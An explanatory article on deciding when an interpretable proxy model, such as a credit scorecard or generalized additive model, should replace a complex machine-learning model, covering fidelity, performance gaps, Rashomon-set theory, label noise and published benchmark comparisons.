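# Benchmarking a complex machine-learning model against an interpretable proxy: when the simpler model should replace it

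## The replacement rule and the terms it uses

Benchmarking against an interpretable proxy tests whether a machine-learning model's complexity is justified. An analyst builds a second model for the same prediction task, simple enough for a person to follow, and compares the two on cases not used to build either. If the simple model predicts nearly as well, the analyst uses it in place of the complex one. If it predicts much worse, the complex model must be relying on something the simple one leaves out, and the analyst cannot use the simple model to explain what that is.

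Lending offers a concrete case. A bank that turns down an applicant because of a credit score needs to explain which parts of the credit record were to blame, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out. Suppose the bank has two models to choose from. One fits on a page. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, built such a scorecard from public data on 150,000 borrowers, to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years:

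| Borrower's record | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |
| Share of revolving credit in use (capped at 1.5, rounded to one decimal) | 10 × the share |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
| Any earlier delinquency | +9 |

The total converts into a probability: 2.8% for 9 points or fewer, 14.0% for 10 to 14, 26.8% for 15 to 17, and so on up to 90.0% for 25 or more. For example, a 40-year-old applicant is using 60% of her available credit and has nine open accounts, no real estate loan and one earlier delinquency. She gets 6 + 1 + 9 = 16 points, a risk of 26.8%. Without the delinquency she would have 7 points and a risk of 2.8%. A loan officer can do this sum by hand and, if her application is rejected, tell her exactly why.

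The bank's other model is an ensemble of boosted trees. It sums the predictions of several hundred small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In such a model, the effect of credit use on predicted risk can vary with payment history, the age of the credit file and other factors, so the bank has no table of points to give the applicant.

Which model the bank should use depends on how much better the trees predict. Published results do not settle this in advance, so the bank will have to compare the models on its own loans. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid; 0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect, and a "point"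 is 0.01.) But in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) found smaller differences on loans from the American platform Lending Club. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.6653, and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, had 0.6687. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one plotted curve per input and sometimes a few terms for pairs of inputs, had the highest AUC, at 0.6744. They did not tune these models extensively, so more tuning might have changed the order.

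### Terms

A complex model is one whose computation is too large or tangled for a person to follow, such as the boosted trees above or a neural network. An interpretable model has a form restricted before training so that its intended users can follow how it reaches a prediction. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, describe this restriction as a choice of which set of models to search, for example all decision trees of depth 3. Restricting the form may not be enough for those users, however. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn that even a linear model can be hard to interpret once it has many inputs and interactions.

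Complexity is a different problem from secrecy, and a simpler model solves only the problem of complexity. If a bank kept the five-line scorecard secret, applicants would know nothing about it, but any employee with access could follow it. If the bank instead published every one of its boosted trees, the model would no longer be secret, but its computation would be as hard to follow as before.

A proxy is an interpretable model that an analyst compares with a complex model on the same task, however the proxy was trained. Write *y* for the recorded outcome of a case, *b*(*x*) for the complex model's prediction from the inputs *x*, and *g*(*x*) for the proxy's. There are two main kinds of proxy. A direct proxy is trained on the outcomes, which pushes *g*(*x*) towards *y*. A surrogate is trained on the complex model's predictions, which pushes *g*(*x*) towards *b*(*x*). The Society of Actuaries'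 *Surrogate Models* sets out to compare both kinds on French motor insurance claims, using a conventional generalized linear model (the standard sort of pricing formula), an XGBoost model, and a second generalized linear model as the surrogate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers instead use "surrogate" to mean a fast emulator of a slow computer simulation, and that the emulator may well be opaque itself.

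The performance gap is the complex model's score minus the proxy's, on the same unseen cases and by a measure chosen beforehand. Fidelity is how closely the proxy's outputs agree with the complex model's, whether or not either is right. For yes-or-no predictions, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, define it as the percentage of test cases that both models classify the same way. For numerical predictions the usual measure is

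R² = 1 − Σ(*g*(*x*) − *b*(*x*))² / Σ(*b*(*x*) − *b̄*)²,

where *b̄* is the complex model's average prediction. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The outcome *y* appears nowhere in the formula.

High fidelity keeps the gap small, because two classifiers can differ in accuracy only through the cases on which they disagree. A proxy with 95% fidelity can therefore be at most 5 percentage points less accurate than the complex model. But a small gap does not imply high fidelity. If two models are each right 80% of the time but make their mistakes on entirely different cases, they disagree on 40% of cases even though the gap is zero.

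The last term, comprehensibility, is how well the intended users can understand, predict and check a model. It is the hardest to quantify. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, tried to measure it by giving data scientists explanations of a model without its predictions and asking them to work out the predictions. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on a toolkit of explanation methods, their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%.

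### The two halves of the rule

A proxy should replace the complex model if it performs nearly as well, but it fails as an explanation of that model if it performs much worse.

The first half of the rule requires better predictions to justify a more complex model. The bank with boosted trees finds it harder to check its model and to tell applicants why it refused them. If the trees hardly improve on the scorecard, the bank takes on these difficulties for little benefit. This reasoning assumes that the score measures what the bank cares about, which is not always true. Chi and Birbil prove that a high AUC does not guarantee useful decisions at the cut-offs a lender applies. The reasoning also assumes that the test cases resemble future ones, and that a small average gap does not hide a large one for some group of borrowers. The conclusion applies only to the task tested. In *Gradient Boosted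 Risk Scores* (2026), a points-based method performs about as well as XGBoost on yes-or-no outcomes and time until an event, but XGBoost is significantly better when the outcome is a continuous quantity.

The second half rests on simple arithmetic. If the complex model is right on 90% of cases and the proxy on 80%, then on at least 10% of cases the complex model is right where the proxy is wrong, and nothing in the proxy can account for those correct answers. This assumes that someone made a serious attempt at the proxy. If a careless scorecard loses badly to boosted trees, the result shows little except that the scorecard was built carelessly. Even a careful attempt faces a limit. According to the ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, a surrogate has to be simple enough for people to understand yet complex enough to represent the original.

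A proxy can perform well without being a good explanation, so the converse of the second half does not hold. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which applies philosophical work on opacity to astronomy, points out that a model that replicates a black box's results shows one way the black box might work, which may not be the way it does work. This hardly matters for replacement, because a bank that has switched to the scorecard has no black box left to explain, but it matters a good deal if the bank keeps its boosted trees and shows applicants the scorecard as an explanation of them.

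The rule gives no answer when the simpler model's performance falls between "nearly as well" and "much worse", and people disagree about such cases. *AI Explainability 360* reports that a model made of two rules with three conditions each predicts repayment of home-equity credit with 72% accuracy, against about 74% for the best model of any kind, and treats the two as close. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a generalized additive model (GAM), the family of curve-adding models to which the EBM belongs. It treats the difference as a real loss of accuracy, and favours keeping the black box and explaining it with separate tools. The measures differ, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but both are about two points, and the papers disagree about how much a gap of that size matters.

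### Where the rule came from

Researchers have paired opaque models with readable ones since at least the 1990s, when they tried to extract rules from neural networks. Their aim was to explain the network, and most did not consider discarding it. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) defined the task as producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. He also addressed the objection that anyone who wants to understand a model could train a readable one in the first place. He answered that neural networks predict better on some problems.

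Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree from the network's classifications. It first replaces the recorded outcomes of the training cases with those classifications. Then, at each branch of the tree, it generates artificial cases that fit the branches above and has the network classify those as well. It can generate as many cases as it needs, so it doesn't run short of data as the branches multiply, as an ordinary tree algorithm does. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from the recorded outcomes. In the terms above, C4.5's tree is a direct proxy and TREPAN's is a surrogate.

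| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On heart disease, the direct proxy trails the network by 13.5 points. The surrogate trails it by only 2.7, or about eight of the 303 patients in the dataset. Someone who had tried only C4.5 would have concluded that no readable tree could do the network's job. The surrogates did not need to be larger to be more accurate: on protein-coding DNA, the C4.5 tree had 155 internal nodes and the TREPAN tree had 10. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, a later case study of TREPAN, reported a tree that matched the accuracy of a network for predicting the dollar–mark exchange rate,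 so accuracy was no longer a reason to keep the network.

Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (3rd ed., 2025) draws that conclusion in general terms. If a surrogate's R² is close to 1, its user might want to replace the complex model with it, though Molnar doesn't specify how close it must be. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) gives a milder version, in which a surrogate that is similar enough to the black box can be interpreted in its place, but the black box still makes the predictions.

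Both versions judge the proxy by fidelity, which should not be the only test for replacement. High fidelity keeps the performance gap small, but a direct proxy may match the complex model's accuracy while making different mistakes, and a fidelity test would wrongly reject it. Molnar and colleagues judged by performance in their 2020 paper. They list the unnecessary use of complex models among the field's common pitfalls, meaning the use of an opaque model where an interpretable one would perform better, just as well, or only negligibly worse. They would favour the complex model only when its extra performance is "both significant and relevant". A gain is significant if it is unlikely to be an accident of the test sample, and relevant if it is large enough to matter to the people using the model. A bank with millions of loans to test on could find a gain that is significant but too small to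 matter. The paper leaves the final decision to the practitioner, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who chooses the complex model.

A contest that FICO ran in 2018 shows how people fall into this pitfall. The company released data on home-equity credit applications and, as Cynthia Rudin recounts in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), told entrants to create a black box and then explain it. The vast majority did, according to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). Yet Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes. Neither source is neutral, since Rudin is a committed opponent of black boxes in high-stakes decisions and the 2021 paper comes from a team that built an interpretable model for the contest.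 However, the two-rule model in *AI Explainability 360* used the same data, and its loss of about two points is modest for such a short model.

Banking supervisors have since given much the same advice. According to Schwartz and colleagues' summary, a 2023 European Banking Authority paper recommends that banks avoid overly complex modelling choices when simpler approaches yield similar results.

### The order of steps

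Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with linear models and decision trees, moving on through GAMs, and turning to more complex models only after that, with a careful measurement of performance along the way. Many organisations come to the question from the other end, with a complex model already running. The steps are much the same for both:

1. Settle who has to follow the model, and for what purpose. A scorecard for loan officers and a set of curves for statisticians are both interpretable, but to different people.
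2. Judge whether a simple model is likely to come close on this kind of data.
3. Choose the performance measure, and fix the margin, which is the largest gap that will count as negligible. Both choices have to come before the results, or the results will influence them.
4. Build the strongest proxy that the intended users can still follow, with as much care as went into the complex model. The heart disease figures are a reason to try both a direct proxy and a surrogate.
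5. Score the proxy and the complex model on the same unseen cases, and record the fidelity along with the gap.
6. Have the intended users try the proxy, to find out whether they can in fact predict and check what it does.
7. If the gap is within the margin and the users can follow the proxy, replace the complex model. If the gap is too wide, improve the proxy and test it again on fresh cases, or keep the complex model and stop presenting the proxy as an explanation of it.

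## When a simple model can be expected to match a complex one

Building a good proxy takes work, so an analyst will want to judge beforehand whether it can succeed. Leo Breiman (2001) wrote in *Statistical Modeling* that accuracy generally requires complex methods and that simple, interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better.

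His main evidence came from decision trees and random forests. A random forest, which Breiman invented, grows many trees on the same data with some randomness in each, and lets them vote. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten datasets he compared, though the gap varied a great deal. These are five of them:

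| Dataset | Forest error | Single-tree error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% | 1.1 |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% | 3.0 |
| Glass types | 22.0% | 30.4% | 8.4 |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% | 9.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% | 10.9 |

In the same paper, Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, an observation other researchers later used to argue against the dilemma. With 30 inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five for a linear regression, and generally many of these come within 1% of the best fit. When he removed 2–3% of the training cases, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa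 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

The effect also appears in lending. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran seven methods on the home-equity data from FICO's 2018 contest. All seven were between 70% and 74% accurate, but the models relied on different inputs. Scrambling an outside risk score raised the loss by 18% for the boosted trees but only 2% for the logistic regression. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raised it by 3% for the boosted trees and 23% for the logistic regression.

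Breiman thought this variety was a reason to distrust any single simple model, and he suggested averaging many competing models as one remedy. Rudin and her collaborators were more optimistic, reasoning that if a dataset has a great many good models, some of them are probably simple.

### The Rashomon set

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned that hunch into a theorem. Take a class of models *F* and a set of training data. Write *L̂*(*f*) for the average loss of model *f* on those data, where the loss is a penalty for each bad prediction, and write *f̂* for the model in the class with the lowest average loss. The Rashomon set is

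*R*(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L̂*(*f*) ≤ *L̂*(*f̂*) + θ },

where θ is the tolerance. If the loss counts errors, the best model errs on 20% of cases and θ is 0.01, then every model that errs on 21% or fewer belongs to the set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs.

This definition is based on how well a model fits the training cases. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) points out that more traditional definitions require good performance on unseen data. A proxy must also perform well on unseen data, so a theorem about the training set needs a second part showing that the result holds for new cases.

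The theorem concerns a complex class, such as deep decision trees, and a simple class contained in it, such as shallow ones. The distance between two functions is a measure of how far apart their predictions are, which is much the same thing that fidelity measures for a proxy and its complex model. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the complex class has a Rashomon set large enough to hold several separate balls. A ball is made up of all the functions within a distance δ of its centre. The centres are more than 2δ apart, so the balls do not overlap.
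2. Suppose also that every complex function in the Rashomon set has a simple function within δ of it.
3. Each ball's centre then has a simple neighbour, and that neighbour must lie inside the ball.
4. Since the balls lie inside the Rashomon set and do not overlap, the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

Another assumption is that the loss is smooth, meaning that two functions with similar predictions have similar losses. Formally, their losses on any case can differ by at most a constant *K* times the distance between the two functions. Squared error on bounded predictions meets this condition, but a count of errors does not, because a tiny change in a borrower's score can move it across the cut-off.

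The second part of the theorem deals with new cases. With probability greater than 1 − ε, the average loss of each of these simple models on new cases differs from its training loss by at most

2*K*·*Rₙ* + *b*·√(ln(2/ε) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of training cases, *b* is the largest possible loss, and *Rₙ* measures how well the simple class could fit purely random labels. A simple class fits random labels badly, so *Rₙ* is small and the training results are a fair guide.

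The argument depends mainly on the assumption that every good complex model has a simple function close to it. For the best complex model, this means that some simple model has a training loss at most *K*δ higher. If that increase is within the tolerance, the Rashomon set already contains a simple model, and further balls only add more simple models to choose from. Without the assumption, having many good models does not guarantee that any of them is simple, because the simple functions could all lie in a part of the complex class where no model predicts well.

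Rudin and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that simple tree models can come close to complex ones, because shallow trees approximate deeper ones and any boosted ensemble of trees is equivalent to some single, deeper tree. But that single tree may be far too deep for anyone to read. A bank needs a small tree that closely approximates the ensemble, and whether one exists depends on the bank's data.

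A simple class could in principle contain a good model by chance, even if it does not approximate the complex class closely. Semenova and colleagues consider a simple class drawn at random from a complex class of 100,000 functions. If 1% of the complex functions are good, a sample of 526 makes the guarantee hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156. They acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class this way, and the proportions of good functions they measured are far smaller. For trees of depth seven, the proportions they call large are around 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%, so a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ functions. Good simple models in real data must therefore exist because the simple class approximates the complex one well.

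Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't identify the simple model. Finding the best small tree or whole-number scorecard can be very hard computationally, and an analyst who uses a weak search algorithm may miss a model that exists.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

The theorem does not explain why so many datasets would have large Rashomon sets. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose that noise in the outcomes is one cause. An outcome is noisy if the inputs do not determine it. For example, of two borrowers with identical credit records, one may repay while the other loses her job and defaults. Limited data may be another cause. *VAR* (2025) cites work finding that limited data alone make several indistinguishably good models inevitable.

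An invented example shows how noise in the recorded outcomes affects error rates. Suppose a tree with 4 leaves errs on 12% of cases and a tree with 12 leaves errs on 6%. If each recorded outcome is then flipped with probability ρ = 0.25, a model that used to err on a share *e* of cases now errs on *e*(1 − ρ) + (1 − *e*)ρ, which simplifies to *e*(1 − 2ρ) + ρ. To discourage needless complexity, the analyst also adds a penalty of half a percentage point per leaf to each tree's error rate.

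| | 4-leaf tree | 12-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|
| Error, clean outcomes | 12% | 6% |
| Error, 25% of outcomes flipped | 31% | 28% |
| Charge for leaves | 2 | 6 |
| Error plus charge, clean | 14 | 12 |
| Error plus charge, noisy | 33 | 34 |

Noise in the outcomes has halved the gap between the trees, from 6 points to 3. The gap no longer exceeds the 4-point penalty for the larger tree's eight extra leaves, so the analyst picks the smaller tree.

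The 2023 argument reaches a similar conclusion in four steps. The first is that noise raises the variance of the loss. For a model with error rate *e*, this variance is *e*(1 − *e*), so noise raises it from 0.056 to 0.202 for the 12-leaf tree. If the analyst estimates that tree's error from 200 cases, the standard error rises from 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points.

Second, higher variance makes results on training data a worse guide to new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the error of any model in the Rashomon set on new cases exceeds its training error by at most

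(2/3*n*)·ln(*M*/ε) + √((2σ²/*n*)·ln(*M*/ε)),

where σ² is the largest variance of the loss among the models in the set and *M* is the number of those models. (The set here consists of models with nearly the lowest error on new cases.) More noise means a larger σ² and a looser limit. A looser limit only permits worse generalization and doesn't prove it, so they also checked by experiment. On four real datasets, the difference between training and held-out accuracy for trees of a fixed depth grew as they flipped more labels.

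Third, the analyst notices the problem and restricts the model class. Analysts usually notice it through cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and tests the model on it. Semenova and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the depth of single trees and the number of trees in boosted models, and both decreased as the noise increased.

Fourth, good models make up a larger share of the restricted class. As trees get deeper, the number of possible trees grows much faster than the number of good ones. The paper proves this for fully grown trees, provided that the leaves classify cleanly enough and some inputs are unhelpful. It finds the same pattern for trees and linear models across 19 datasets. When a larger share of the models are good, the analyst has a better chance of finding one that is simpler still.

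Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculate how much simpler the models should get. Suppose an analyst minimizes the error rate plus a penalty λ for each unit of complexity, such as a leaf. They prove that randomly flipping a share ρ of the outcomes has the same effect, on average, as keeping the outcomes clean and raising the penalty to λ/(1 − 2ρ). At ρ = 0.25 the penalty doubles, which is why the extra leaves in the example no longer reduce the error enough to offset their penalty. In their experiments on recidivism and credit data, the best trees had fewer leaves as the noise rose from zero to 30%, roughly as the formula predicts. The result assumes every outcome is equally likely to flip, and it holds for the average over many draws of the noise, so a single draw can give a different tree when the dataset is small.

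The source of the noise also matters. If it is real chance, as with the borrower who loses her job, the 3-point gap is the true one, because no model could have predicted the flipped outcomes. But if clerks recorded a quarter of the outcomes wrongly, the larger tree is still 6 points better at predicting what actually happened, and a test against the faulty records shows only half of that advantage. An analyst who knows the rate of recording errors, ρ, can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2ρ, provided the errors are random.

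The argument has a more serious gap at its third step, because averaging models is another response to high variance besides restricting the model class. Breiman cites researchers who averaged many logistic regressions, each using 4 of 15 available inputs, to predict which chemicals were toxic. The average was significantly more accurate than a single four-input model. A random forest works on the same principle, so even if a shallow tree predicts noisy data as well as a deep one, a forest can still outperform both. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments and lacks tight theoretical bounds.

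### Rudin's reply to Breiman

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this theory to argue that Breiman's two observations generally cannot both hold for the same data. When outcomes are noisy enough to produce many good models, and simple functions can approximate complex ones, accuracy and simplicity do not conflict.

She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he had a narrow idea of simplicity. His simple models were linear models and decision trees from CART, a 1984 program he helped create. CART chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimizes the tree as a whole. A linear model of reoffending assumes that risk changes with age at a constant rate, but the risk actually falls and then levels off. A GAM can represent that curve and still fit on a page.

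Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), commented on Breiman's 2001 paper that his models performed equally well on test data with anything from 27 to 36 borrower characteristics. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm. Her own example is predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, where boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

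Breiman's own results partly support her. In predicting the survival of 155 hepatitis patients, he reports 12.3% error for a forest and 17.4% for logistic regression. A forest that used only one of the 19 inputs had 14.3% error, which is about three more patients misclassified than with the full forest. A model with one input can be plotted as a curve, however many trees it contains. But Breiman needed the full forest to find out which input to use.

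Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. Image recognition has little noise in this sense, because the photograph itself determines whether "chair" is the right label. She puts language in the same category and says complex neural networks dominate both fields. The table of forests and trees fits this division fairly well. The gap between forest and tree is smallest for diabetes, where even the forest errs on a quarter of cases, and largest for handwritten digits, which people can read almost perfectly. The glass data are an exception, because the forest's error is nearly as high as for diabetes but the single tree is 8.4 points worse. That dataset has only 214 cases in six classes, so the forest's errors may come more from a shortage of data than from noise.

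Language also shows that noise is not enough for a simple model to match a complex one. Predicting the next word is noisy by Rudin's own definition, because many different words can follow the same opening of a sentence, yet no small tree or scorecard predicts it nearly as well as a neural network. Many good models also exist for this task, since *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes neural networks that perform equally well while working differently inside. Simple models still fail because no function that fits on a page makes nearly the same predictions as any of these networks.

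Rudin co-wrote all the main papers behind this theory, from the 2019 theorem to the work on penalties. The proofs hold regardless of her views on black boxes, but much of the support for the claim that their assumptions usually fit real tabular data has come from a single research group.

### Signs to check beforehand

The simplest check is whether the inputs determine the outcome. A bank can look for past borrowers with identical or nearly identical records and count how often their outcomes differed. If 80 of 100 identical borrowers repaid, every model must give all 100 the same prediction, so even the best will be wrong about 20 of them. When such borrowers often have different outcomes, boosted trees have less room to outperform a simple model. This result applies only to the inputs the bank has now. Breiman describes noise as the effect of variables that nobody measured, and new data,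 such as a borrower's bank transactions, could make the outcome more predictable. A complex model might then outperform a simple one.

Another check is to run several standard algorithms and compare their scores. Semenova, Rudin and Parr did this on 38 tabular datasets with logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. To estimate each Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data. Wherever the ratio was large, all five algorithms scored within about 5 points of each other. They therefore suggest treating similar scores as an easily computed sign of a large Rashomon set, though they also found datasets where the scores were similar and the ratio was small.

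A five-point band is wide for a lender, since people disagree about whether even a two-point gap is acceptable. The scores are more useful than the label "similar". If logistic regression or a small tree scores as well as the boosted trees, the bank already has a competitive simple model and hardly needs the theory. If the simple methods trail by a few points, the theory gives some reason to keep looking for a better simple model, because these are the weak simple methods that Rudin blames for Breiman's pessimism. Counting how often the models disagree on individual cases is also useful, because five algorithms that make the same predictions are not evidence of many different good models.

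Tuning results can also suggest that a simple model will be enough. An analyst can grow trees of depth one to seven and plot held-out error against depth. If the error stops falling at depth three or four, or if cross-validation repeatedly selects strong penalties and few boosted trees, the data probably do not support much complexity. Boner and colleagues report that trees with only 4 to 10 leaves matched black-box accuracy on eight recidivism and credit datasets.

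The form of the inputs also matters. Columns such as age, income and earlier delinquencies each mean something on their own, so a short formula may be able to use them well, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours. A simple model is therefore less likely to match a complex one on images, but it is still possible. One of the 38 datasets involved telling handwritten zeros from ones, a task where the outcome has practically no noise, and very shallow trees fitted it well.

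## How large the gap has been in published comparisons

Researchers have measured the gap between simple and complex models for more than thirty years. Their results range from no gap to a simple model scoring little more than a third as high as the complex one. Differences between datasets explain part of that range, and the choice of models explains much of the rest. A linear formula and an explainable boosting machine (EBM) are both interpretable but can perform very differently, and complex models keep improving.

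### Early results

Robert Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested about the simplest model possible. His program picks one input and makes a rule from it alone. He compared these rules with decision trees on 16 datasets that researchers often used at the time. On most of them, the rules were only a few percentage points less accurate.

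The statistician David Hand offered a general explanation in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). A simple model captures most of the predictable structure in the data, so each further refinement adds less. A small gain on test data can also disappear when the model is used, because the population changes, some recorded outcomes are wrong, or the test measured the wrong kind of error.

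A larger body of evidence comes from medicine, where Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies comparing logistic regression with machine-learning methods for predicting patients' outcomes. In the 145 comparisons they judged to be at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero, with an uncertainty of about 0.03 either way. In the other 137, machine learning was clearly ahead, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. That lead could therefore come more from how researchers ran the comparisons than from the models.

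The simple models in this early work were mostly single rules and linear formulas. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) presents the first large-scale comparison of ways to fit generalized additive models (GAMs) and describes them as more accurate than simple linear models and still easy to interpret. Later researchers have mostly studied how close GAMs come to the accuracy of boosted trees and neural networks.

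### GAMs against the usual complex models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other models on 20 tabular datasets, half with yes-or-no outcomes and half with numerical ones. Of the other models, two were classical interpretable ones (a decision tree and a linear or logistic regression) and five were complex (random forests, two boosted-tree programs and two neural networks). They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 model runs in total. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

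That conclusion rules out the idea that only a black box can be accurate, but a black box could still be more accurate on a particular dataset. Twenty datasets are also too few for a bank to know what to expect from its own loans.

A much larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested only interpretable models. It ran 16 methods, nine for numerical outcomes and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, on 216 real datasets. The models were kept small enough to read, for example by limiting decision trees to a depth of 6. The results show how much the measured gap could depend on which interpretable model an analyst picks, but not how far interpretable models trail boosted trees.

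For numerical outcomes, the choice of interpretable model matters a lot. EBMs ranked first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula that fits the data), a GAM built from small neural networks, and a linear model with added squares and products of the inputs. Decision trees and plain linear models were in the bottom group. The ranking was similar when Billa and colleagues tested the models on cases whose outcomes were distributed differently from those in training. An analyst who tries only linear regression may therefore find a wide gap that an EBM would have narrowed.

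For yes-or-no outcomes, Billa and colleagues found no such order. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a basic probability model, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped. They then tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size and the balance between its classes, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked for most pairs of methods on numerical outcomes but almost never on yes-or-no outcomes. A bank predicting default therefore has little reason to assume that one kind of interpretable model will suit its data and has to try several.

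The way researchers set up a model can also decide the result. An earlier study found that the neural-network GAM could beat EBMs. Billa and colleagues found the opposite and attributed the disagreement to the earlier researchers not letting the EBM use any terms for pairs of inputs.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, compared a new GAM with complex models on a much larger scale. They used TALENT, a collection of 300 tabular datasets with published results for about 30 models. Without tuning for individual datasets, their GAM came 11th of 29 on numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 on classification. They also compared every model's score with a standard neural network's. The GAM was just ahead of the network on average, and its results varied across datasets in much the same way as those of the leading boosted-tree programs.

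However, this GAM is harder to read than most because it has a surface for every pair of inputs as well as a curve for each input. With 10 inputs it has 45 surfaces, and with 30 it has 435, which is more than a loan officer could check. The researchers reported that a version with curves alone did less well, so this GAM's place in the ranking comes partly from giving up some of the simplicity that a proxy needs.

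### A test on shifted data

A model in use will meet cases unlike those it learned from, and Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether a GAM copes with them better than LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program. They worked with datasets that had numerical inputs and outcomes:

1. A search program marked out a connected region of the inputs, such as houses within a certain range of sizes and ages. It looked for regions that a basic learner, trained on all the other cases, predicted badly.
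2. The researchers trained the GAM and LightGBM on the cases outside the region and tested them on those inside it.
3. They compared each model's R² in the region with its R² on an ordinary test. (Here R² measures agreement with the recorded outcomes, not with another model.)
4. They dropped datasets on which both models failed, or on which both still did almost perfectly. This left 22.

The GAM's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets. The average difference was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.49. Two datasets account for much of that average. On laptop prices, LightGBM's R² fell by 2.74 and the GAM's by 0.62, and the "treasury" dataset shows a similar contrast. Without those two, the GAM's average advantage drops to 0.10. Its median advantage over all 22 is 0.12.

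A likely reason is that a smooth curve continues across a stretch with no training cases, whereas a tree predicts in flat steps. The result favours the simpler model, but the test covered only new cases with unfamiliar inputs, where the relation between inputs and outcome stayed the same. In a recession that relation changes, because borrowers with the same credit records default more often. The GAM's score fell less, but it may have started lower, so the GAM is not necessarily the more accurate model.

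### Models pretrained on many tables

LightGBM and similar programs are no longer the strongest models to compare an interpretable proxy against. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. A bank could give it past loans with their outcomes, together with new applications, and it would predict the new outcomes without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 29 million parameters. Each prediction depends on those parameters and on the past loans supplied with the application, so a loan officer could not follow the computation.

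Two public leaderboards compare these models with older ones. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 they judged to represent real prediction tasks. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced the second leaderboard, BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets. Some of its tasks require a model to predict later events from earlier ones, or to predict for groups absent from the training data, such as the patients of a new hospital.

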